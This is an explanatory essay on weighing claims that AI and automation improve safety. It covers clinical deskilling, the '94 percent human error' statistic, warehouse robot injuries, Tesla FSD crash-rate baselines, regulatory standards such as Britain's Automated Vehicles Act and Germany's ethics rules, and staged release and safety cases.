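Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* cites a 2026 survey of US health workers in which 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses were worried about losing their skills. The American College of Physicians (ACP) made competence one of three principles in its August 2026 position paper on AI, published in Annals of Internal Medicine (ACP, *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice*, 2026).

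Concern that AI erodes doctors' skills far exceeds the evidence for it. Sánchez searched four databases in the summer of 2026 for studies of doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI, and found only the one from Poland. He selected the studies alone and did not aim to find every one, so he may have missed some. He classifies the Polish result as a signal that needs testing, but considers the benefits of AI detection in breast screening and colonoscopy demonstrated. Yuichi Mori, one of the Polish study's authors, also told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm its result. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues as "a reassuring signal" that doctors may learn from AI.

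Sánchez adds that trial design may partly explain the imbalance, because trials are usually large enough to detect a benefit but seldom large enough to detect a harm. The lack of strong evidence for deskilling therefore does little to rule it out.

Trainees may be at greater risk than experienced doctors, because they might never acquire the skill. Bainbridge reported the same worry about the operators of automated plants. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem alongside the loss of existing skills. In the clearest experiment, which was outside medicine, researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked 52 software engineers to complete a programming task, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards about what they had learned, and the others averaged 67 percent. A single task is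 weak evidence about years of medical training, but the result shows that people can complete work with AI without learning how to do it.

### When lost skill harms patients

A doctor's lost skill harms patients only when the AI is unavailable, makes a mistake the doctor should catch, or is used on a patient unlike those in its training data. Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine, told AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor’s ability to think?* that he can no longer read a map and doesn't mind, but doctors may still need the skills they lose because a hospital's AI may not always be working.

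The Polish figures can show how much availability matters. Suppose that detection without AI really did fall by 6 points because of AI. Whether doctors find more adenomas overall then depends on how often they have the AI and how much it helps compared with their old, unaided performance. If AI is on for a share s of examinations and adds g points to the old rate, the total improves when:

g × s > 6 × (1 − s)

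| Assumption about detection with AI | Change from the old rate (g) | AI must be on for more than |
|---|---|---|
| The trials measured the gain against doctors at their old level | +8 points | 43% of examinations |
| Doctors in the trials' comparison groups had already lost 6 points | +2 points | 75% of examinations |
| The Polish rate with AI is typical | −3 points | no share is enough |

Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility in the second row. In many trials, the same doctors may work with AI on some days and without it on others. If using AI makes them worse at working without it, the comparison group's results suffer and AI looks more helpful than it is. The third row attributes the whole fall in Poland to AI, the least favourable reading of an uncertain result. Where AI is nearly always on, as it could be in a well-equipped clinic, the first two assumptions both give a net gain.

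Catching the AI's mistakes is harder than coping without it, because nobody announces the mistakes. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that 88 percent of its alerts were false. Doctors see one patient at a time, so they could hardly have noticed the pattern. But a doctor who can still recognise sepsis without the program has some chance of saving the patients it misses.

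A skill can also become unnecessary. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalled worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it. This is one surgeon's recollection, and patients who had complications in the meantime may have needed the older skill.

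Keeping a doctor involved may make results worse once AI is clearly better at a task. Medical Economics cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people who were better than the AI improved when they worked with it, but adding a person to an AI that was better alone reduced its performance. In a trial of 50 doctors that Sánchez reviews, the language model GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent on difficult written cases, while doctors scored 76 percent with its help and 74 percent without. If that pattern held for real patients, preserving doctors' unaided skill would do little for ordinary cases but would still matter when the AI fails. An average score does not show whether a doctor can recognise those failures.

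### Measuring unaided skill

Routine detection rates are a poor way to tell whether an individual doctor has lost skill. A hospital would need about 820 examinations without AI from each doctor before the change, and another 820 after it, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The Polish doctors averaged 76 each across the two periods combined.

Recorded examinations would need far fewer cases. A hospital could ask doctors to find adenomas in videos, or cancers in mammograms, that experts have already assessed. Doctors would review one set without AI and another with AI that is wrong in some cases. The first set would measure unaided skill and the second automation bias. Airline pilots already take regular simulator tests, and Wachter suggests designing medical AI that occasionally tests its users. But people may concentrate harder during a test than during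 routine work, so doctors could score well and still be inattentive at work.

To find out whether AI causes the loss, researchers need to compare doctors who use it with doctors who have not. They could introduce AI at some hospitals months before others, choosing the order at random, and compare how well doctors in the two groups perform without AI over the same period. A national change like the one in Poland would then affect both groups. Retesting doctors after a few weeks without AI would show whether they had lost a skill or only the habit of searching. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for a period with AI and a period without. These trials would need long gaps between periods if the effects of AI persist.

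Hospitals would also have to record how often the AI is unavailable and which patients it fails on, since a small loss of skill matters more if doctors often have to work without the AI. They need to start measuring doctors' performance before the AI is introduced, because once every doctor uses it, there are no unaided doctors left for comparison.

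## How to test a claim that an AI system will make things safer

These eight questions cover what someone would need to know to estimate net risk. The baseline comes first because a wrong one makes every later answer unreliable. Hospitals and other organizations need a baseline before they start using AI, because once a system is in use, its supporters can pick the comparison that suits them.

1. Compared with what? The baseline is whatever people would really use without the new system. For a car with partial automation, that is usually the same car with emergency braking.
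2. Which part of the package causes the benefit? New systems often arrive with other improvements, as Nissan's partial automation did with better headlights. A fair comparison changes only the part under test.
3. Who else is exposed? A record of harm to users can leave out pedestrians, patients waiting for an ambulance or people living near a target.
4. Which harms does the claim count, and how much weight does each one get?
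5. Does the activity grow? If the rate of harm falls by a share r, total harm still rises once the activity grows by more than r ÷ (1 − r). A system that halves the rate loses its whole benefit if people do twice as much of the activity.
6. Can many copies fail together? Suppose each of 1,000 clinics loses its AI for one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one clinic is without AI on a typical day, and its neighbours can help. If the clinics share a fault, all of them may lose it on the same day. The average is the same, but nobody has capacity to spare.
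7. Who can take over, how quickly, and with what information?
8. What result would stop the deployment? The developer and the regulator should agree beforehand on a figure, on who measures it and on who can order a halt. Otherwise they can treat every bad result as a reason to collect more data.

### The 94 percent claim

Supporters of self-driving cars have often said that human error causes 94 percent of crashes. Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) traces the figure to a two-page fact sheet, NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015).

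Between 2005 and 2007, NHTSA's researchers investigated 5,470 crashes at the scene. They normally gave each crash one "critical reason", which is often the last failure in the chain of events before the crash. They assigned it to a driver in 94 percent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 percent and to the surroundings, such as a slippery road, in another 2 percent. In the rest, the reason was unknown. NHTSA warned in its fact sheet on the study that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash".

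The warning matters because most crashes have several causes. If a driver with worn tyres brakes too late at a junction where a hedge hides the traffic, the researcher may record only the late braking, even though new tyres or a shorter hedge might also have prevented the crash. The researchers mainly looked at the outside of the vehicles, so they could easily have missed internal faults. In written testimony to Maine's legislature, one resident nevertheless used the figures to argue against compulsory vehicle inspections.

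Even if drivers did cause 94 percent of crashes, replacing them would not prevent 94 percent, since a computer can also misjudge a gap or drive too fast for the weather. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) describes an attempt to get a better estimate from the same crash files. The researchers imagined that every vehicle was self-driving, with perfect sensors and software that never malfunctioned. They assumed such vehicles would prevent crashes due only to a failure to perceive something (23 percent) and crashes involving a drunk, ill or sleeping driver (10 percent).

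That adds up to about a third of the crashes. The other two-thirds might still happen if the cars took the same risks as people. Choices such as speeding and illegal manoeuvres contributed to about 40 percent of the crashes. A company could program its cars to avoid such choices, though passengers might then complain about slow journeys.

According to Driving Vision News, self-driving companies objected that their cars could prevent many more kinds of crash. Waymo's record of 82 percent fewer injury crashes, far more than a third, supports them. It is also consistent with the IIHS study, whose one-third estimate applies if the cars drive too much like people. Self-driving cars could therefore prevent more than a third of crashes. But the estimate also assumes flawless equipment, so a badly designed car could prevent far fewer. In the net-risk formula, both 94 percent and one-third are guesses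 at b, and neither includes n, the new kinds of harm.

### Warehouse robots and two kinds of injury

A claim can mislead by counting only one outcome, even if it uses the right baseline. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran studied injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses, some with robots and some without, between 2016 and 2020. SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds* reports that robots were associated with 40 percent fewer severe injuries and 77 percent more minor ones. Injuries counted as severe if they kept the worker off work for days. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) gives broken bones and traumatic falls as examples of severe injuries.

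The robots took over some dangerous tasks, but the remaining work was more repetitive, and managers expected workers to do more of it, especially in peak periods. The warehouses were not assigned robots at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

Whether the robots reduced harm depends on how many minor injuries one severe injury is worth. Call that number w, and let S and M be the numbers of severe and minor injuries before the robots came. Harm falls if:

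0.40 × S × w > 0.77 × M

If severe and minor injuries were equally common, the robots did more good than harm as long as a severe injury is more than about 1.9 times as bad as a minor one. Most people would rather have two sprains than a broken leg, so in that case the robots did more good than harm. If there were five minor injuries for every severe one, a severe injury would have to be more than 9.6 times as bad, and it is much less obvious that the robots helped overall.

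Whether the work looks safer also depends on whether injuries are counted per hour or per parcel. George Mason University mentions productivity gains of two to four times. If the injury rates are per hour worked, as such rates usually are, and output per hour doubled, then minor injuries per parcel fell by about 11 percent (1.77 ÷ 2 = 0.885). A manager could truthfully report that shipping a parcel had become safer in every way, even though workers got hurt more often per shift.

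In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener classify trade-offs between risks by whether the new harm is the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people.

| | Same people | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of harm | Risk offset: anti-lock brakes prevent some crashes, but the driver runs off the road | Risk transfer: air defence saves soldiers but shoots down friendly aircrew |
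| Different kind of harm | Risk substitution: warehouse workers have fewer fractures and more minor injuries | Risk transformation: a driverless taxi spares its passenger a crash but blocks an ambulance |

A simple count works only for a risk offset, since the other three types require a judgement about severity, fairness or both. Graham and Wiener recommended comparing the risks by likelihood, number of people affected, severity, timing, distribution and the certainty of the evidence, but they gave no formula for making the judgement. They also urged decision-makers to look first for a "risk-superior" option, which reduces both risks. For instance, a warehouse might keep its robots and lower its targets in peak weeks.

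### Tesla's crashes per mile

Tesla compares how far its cars travel between major collisions using FSD, its supervised driver-assistance system, with an estimate for the average American vehicle. In 2025 its finance chief said a car on FSD was ten times safer. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, reports that in November 2026 Tesla claimed nine times fewer major collisions.

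Most of that advantage comes from the baseline. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) reports Tesla's February figure of one major collision per 5.3 million miles for cars using FSD.

| FSD compared with | Miles per major collision | Apparent advantage of FSD |
|---|---|---|
| The average US vehicle | 660,000 | 8.0 times |
| Older Teslas without crash-avoidance features, driven by hand | 855,000 | 6.2 times |
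| Teslas with crash-avoidance features, driven by hand | 2.2 million | 2.4 times |

Only the last row tests FSD, because a buyer can have the same car and leave FSD off. Teslas are 4.1 years old on average, compared with 12.8 for all US vehicles, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted by Carrier Management (2026). Many of the older vehicles have no automatic emergency braking, so the comparison with the US average credits FSD with the benefits of features that other manufacturers also sell.

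The US average also uses a different definition of a crash. Tesla counts a major collision when an airbag or similar restraint deploys in its own car. For other vehicles, it uses a federal survey of crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing, and counts every vehicle involved, including many whose airbags did not deploy. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides, the advantage fell from tenfold to about threefold.

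Tesla defends the towing survey as the closest federal match for severity and says the survey's limitations could skew the result in either direction. It calls the comparison within its own fleet the most direct one and the comparison with the US average only supporting evidence. That ranking is reasonable, but it weakens the headline, which uses the US average.

#### Road type and the choice of miles

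Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and drivers use Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) mostly on motorways. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of evidence for European regulators, separates the 2025 figures for North America by type of road.

| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of hand-driven miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | By hand, with crash-avoidance features |
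|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Main roads | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Busier town streets | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local streets | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |

Across all roads, hand-driven Teslas have about 2.5 times as many major collisions per mile as Teslas using FSD. To remove the effect of road type, we can apply the hand-driven rate for each type of road to the miles FSD drove on it. At those rates, hand-driven Teslas would have had about 752 major collisions over the same distance, while cars using FSD had 382, which lowers the ratio to about 2.0. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, got 1.8 by comparing Tesla's earlier figures with FSD on and off.

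The federal data behind Tesla's US average have no road types that match Tesla's, so the average cannot be split directly into motorway and other crashes. Tesla instead applied the ratio between the two from its own manually driven cars to all US drivers.

Drivers may account for the remaining factor of two, because they decide when to use FSD. Suppose, with invented numbers, that difficult miles have six times as many crashes as easy ones and that FSD makes no difference to either. If 5 percent of FSD miles and 30 percent of hand-driven miles are difficult, the relative crash rates are:

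With FSD: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 6 = 1.25

By hand: 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 6 = 2.50

FSD could appear to halve crashes without preventing any. Tesla acknowledges that its figures do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. The owners who use FSD may also differ from those who don't. The true advantage could be anywhere from substantial to none, and Koopman thinks FSD could even be more dangerous than driving by hand.

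#### Takeovers and missing harms

A driver who sees Tesla's FSD making a dangerous mistake may take over just before the crash. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. A longer window would include more crashes that FSD started, but also some that the driver caused alone, so neither window gives an accurate count by itself. Tesla could publish the results for several windows.

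Tesla's collision figures measure FSD and an attentive driver together. Tesla's evidence for Europe lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for the low collision rates. The figures can't support Elon Musk's suggestion to shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla might soon let drivers text while using FSD, because texting would remove much of the supervision under which Tesla collected the data.

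Tesla's robotaxis use a modified version of the software and give some idea of how it performs without an ordinary driver. Fortune (2026) calculated about one crash per 57,000 miles in Austin, mostly with a human safety monitor on board. Motorhead counts 24 crashes in nearly two million miles after Tesla began removing the monitors, or about one per 80,000 miles. These reports include minor scrapes, so they are not comparable with the figure of 5.3 million miles. In five crashes, a remote operator had taken over driving.

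Tesla's crash count may miss collisions that harm people outside the car. Tesla records a minor collision if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Hitting an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h slows a two-tonne car by only about 2 km/h. A fatal collision could therefore fall below both of Tesla's thresholds unless it sets off a restraint. Koopman adds that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it, and that Tesla publishes no separate death rate.

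Growth in use makes the trend hard to interpret. FSD mileage rose about 4.5 times from 2024 to 2025, but the figures do not show how much of that replaced manual driving. Motorhead reports that crashes have recently grown faster than mileage, and that the share of miles driven off motorways rose from 36 to 42 percent in about a year. At 2025 crash rates, that shift would raise the overall rate by about 7 percent even if the software drove no worse on any road.

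Tesla says it spent several months validating the 2025 collision data with the Dutch vehicle authority, including which crashes it attributed to FSD. That is better than an unaudited company figure, but The Next Web reports that the Dutch approval file is sealed, so outside researchers can't repeat the check. Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions.

The European evidence also includes a test fleet that drove 793,000 miles on FSD without a collision that Tesla attributed to the system. Manually driven Teslas in North America would have had about 1.6 collisions, major and minor combined, over that distance. A fleet no safer than those cars would still have about a one-in-five chance of having no collisions. Trained test drivers were also supervising the system.

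Even a convincing average crash rate would not answer the questions about shared faults and stopping. Koopman points out that NHTSA can order a recall for a specific dangerous behaviour even when the net crash rate is acceptable. A better test would randomly assign FSD to willing owners, count all their crashes whether or not the system was on, and specify in advance what result would lead Tesla to withdraw it.

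### How safe is safe enough?

A regulator with a reliable estimate still needs a rule for deciding. One option is to require the new system to be at least as safe as the present one, as EASA does for single-pilot cruising. How strict this is depends on the present system. The standard is very high if the new system is compared with two airline pilots, but low if it is compared with average drivers, since the average includes drunk drivers.

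Germany's ethics commission on automated driving chose a slightly stronger rule in 2017. It said that regulators should license automated vehicles only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which it called a positive balance of risks. It also said that people who create the risks of travel must not sacrifice people who have no part in them. A car that saved three passengers by swerving into one bystander would fail that second condition, even though fewer people were harmed.

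Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a different baseline, requiring self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Their use must also make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise have been. Under the first requirement, a manufacturer can't pass merely because its cars eliminate drunk driving. The second accounts for growth in traffic, since adding many fairly safe vehicles could still increase the number of deaths.

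However, nobody has a crash rate for careful and competent drivers. The IIHS percentages allow a rough estimate. If such drivers avoided every crash that involved incapacity (10 percent) or a bad decision such as speeding (about 40 percent), they would have about 50 to 60 crashes for every 100 by average drivers, depending on how many crashes involved both. A system with 80 would meet the German rule but not the British one. Waymo, with about 18 injury crashes for every 100 by human drivers, would meet both on the streets where it has been measured.

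The British standard is law but is not yet in use as a licensing test. Under the government's 2025 timetable, permits for pilot passenger services are available from spring 2026, and the full scheme takes effect in the second half of 2027. The Act leaves the details to a statement of safety principles, and the government was still gathering evidence for that statement in 2025.

### The cost of waiting

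A strict rule can also lead to deaths by keeping a useful system off the road. In *The Enemy of Good* (RAND Corporation, 2017), Kalra and Groves simulated US road deaths under different release policies in many possible futures. One policy allowed self-driving cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average driver, while others required them to be 75 or 90 percent safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the futures over the short term and in all of them over the long term. In some futures, the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives.

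The number of lives self-driving cars save depends on how much safer they are than human drivers. As a simplified example, suppose 36,000 people a year die on the roads and self-driving cars do a tenth of the driving. The cars would save 360 lives a year if they were 10 percent safer and 3,240 if they were 90 percent safer.

Suppose that with early release, the cars start at 10 percent and reach 90 percent after ten years. They save 3,600 lives in the first ten years and 16,200 in the next five, for a total of 19,800. If developers who wait take fifteen years to reach 90 percent, because they have less driving to learn from, a strict rule would prevent the cars from saving any of those 19,800 lives. But if developers could still reach 90 percent in ten years through simulation and supervised testing, only the first 3,600 would be lost by waiting. Most of the case for early release in this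 example therefore depends on whether public use makes the cars improve faster.

Kalra and Groves also assumed that the cars really are 10 percent safer when they are released. If the evidence is wrong and they are 10 percent more dangerous, they will cause 360 additional deaths a year until somebody notices. At the current US death rate, a fleet would have to do about 1 percent of the country's driving for a year before anyone could distinguish a difference that small from chance, far more than any company would drive in a trial. This is a good reason to be cautious about a claimed improvement of 10 percent, but not to delay a system whose injury rate is 80 percent lower.

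The risks can also fall unequally. A net saving of 360 lives might consist of 460 fewer deaths among passengers and 100 more among pedestrians, who could fairly object because they gain nothing from the cars. But waiting would mean 460 more passengers die under the old system, although nobody could say in advance who they would be. Graham and Wiener would advise looking for a design that protects both groups, such as a lower speed where people are crossing, before choosing between them.

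A loss of public trust could reverse the result. The Cruise crash and the company's failure to disclose the dragging helped end a large taxi programme. In the example, a scandal that delayed the mature cars by ten years would lead to 32,400 more deaths. Early release would then be worth it only if the chance of such a scandal were below about 61 percent, or below 11 percent if early use did nothing to speed up improvement. Nobody knows the real probability, but a company can lower it by reporting failures promptly.

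### What regulators can detect

Staged release is a compromise between waiting and full deployment. A company starts with a few vehicles or clinics and expands only if the results are good enough. This limits the damage from a shared fault and quickly reveals common failures, but rare ones take longer to appear. If a fault causes a crash once every 10 million miles on average, a first stage of 1 million miles has only about a 10 percent chance of revealing it.

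Early stages of deployment can also make a system look safer than it is, because its users are still paying attention. Complacency, deskilling and extra use may appear only after months of smooth operation. A stage therefore needs to last long enough for habits to change, and each new setting, such as motorways after city streets, needs its own first stage.

Mandatory incident reporting continues after a system's release and can reveal patterns that no single hospital or police force would see. It is useful even without a crash rate, since three cars driving into closed roadworks are enough to justify an investigation. According to a June 2026 letter from Senator Markey's office, NHTSA regards its reports as an early warning of defects, not as a way to compare companies.

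Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to collect mileage, road type and operating conditions. They also wanted reports of events without a crash, including blocked emergency vehicles, sudden stops and illegal passing of school buses. These are much more common than deaths, so they can reveal a fault before it kills anybody. However, a company that reports honestly will look worse than one that doesn't search for problems, unless the regulator checks both.

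A safety case is a structured argument, made before release and with evidence for each step, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. For a driverless taxi, the top claim might be that it is safer than a careful driver on certain streets. The supporting claims would be that the car detects pedestrians at night, that it stops safely when a sensor fails, and that remote staff can respond in time when it requests help. Clymer and colleagues proposed the same method for advanced AI models in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer might argue, for example, that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, or that outside controls would prevent one.

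Writing the argument down can expose a missing step before anyone is hurt. A reviewer who saw the claim that pilots would correct MCAS within four seconds could have asked for a simulator test with all the alarms sounding. But a safety case cannot reveal a hazard that neither its authors nor its reviewers think of, and authors who already believe a system is safe may only collect evidence for that belief. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, about a year after contractors had finished its safety case. In his official review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, largely because the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe.

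Regulators can test a safety claim by paying independent reviewers to look for counterexamples and by tying each assumption to something they can measure later. If a driverless taxi company's safety case assumes that remote staff answer requests for help within ten seconds, the company should report the actual times. Its permit could require it to take cars off the road whenever answers take longer.
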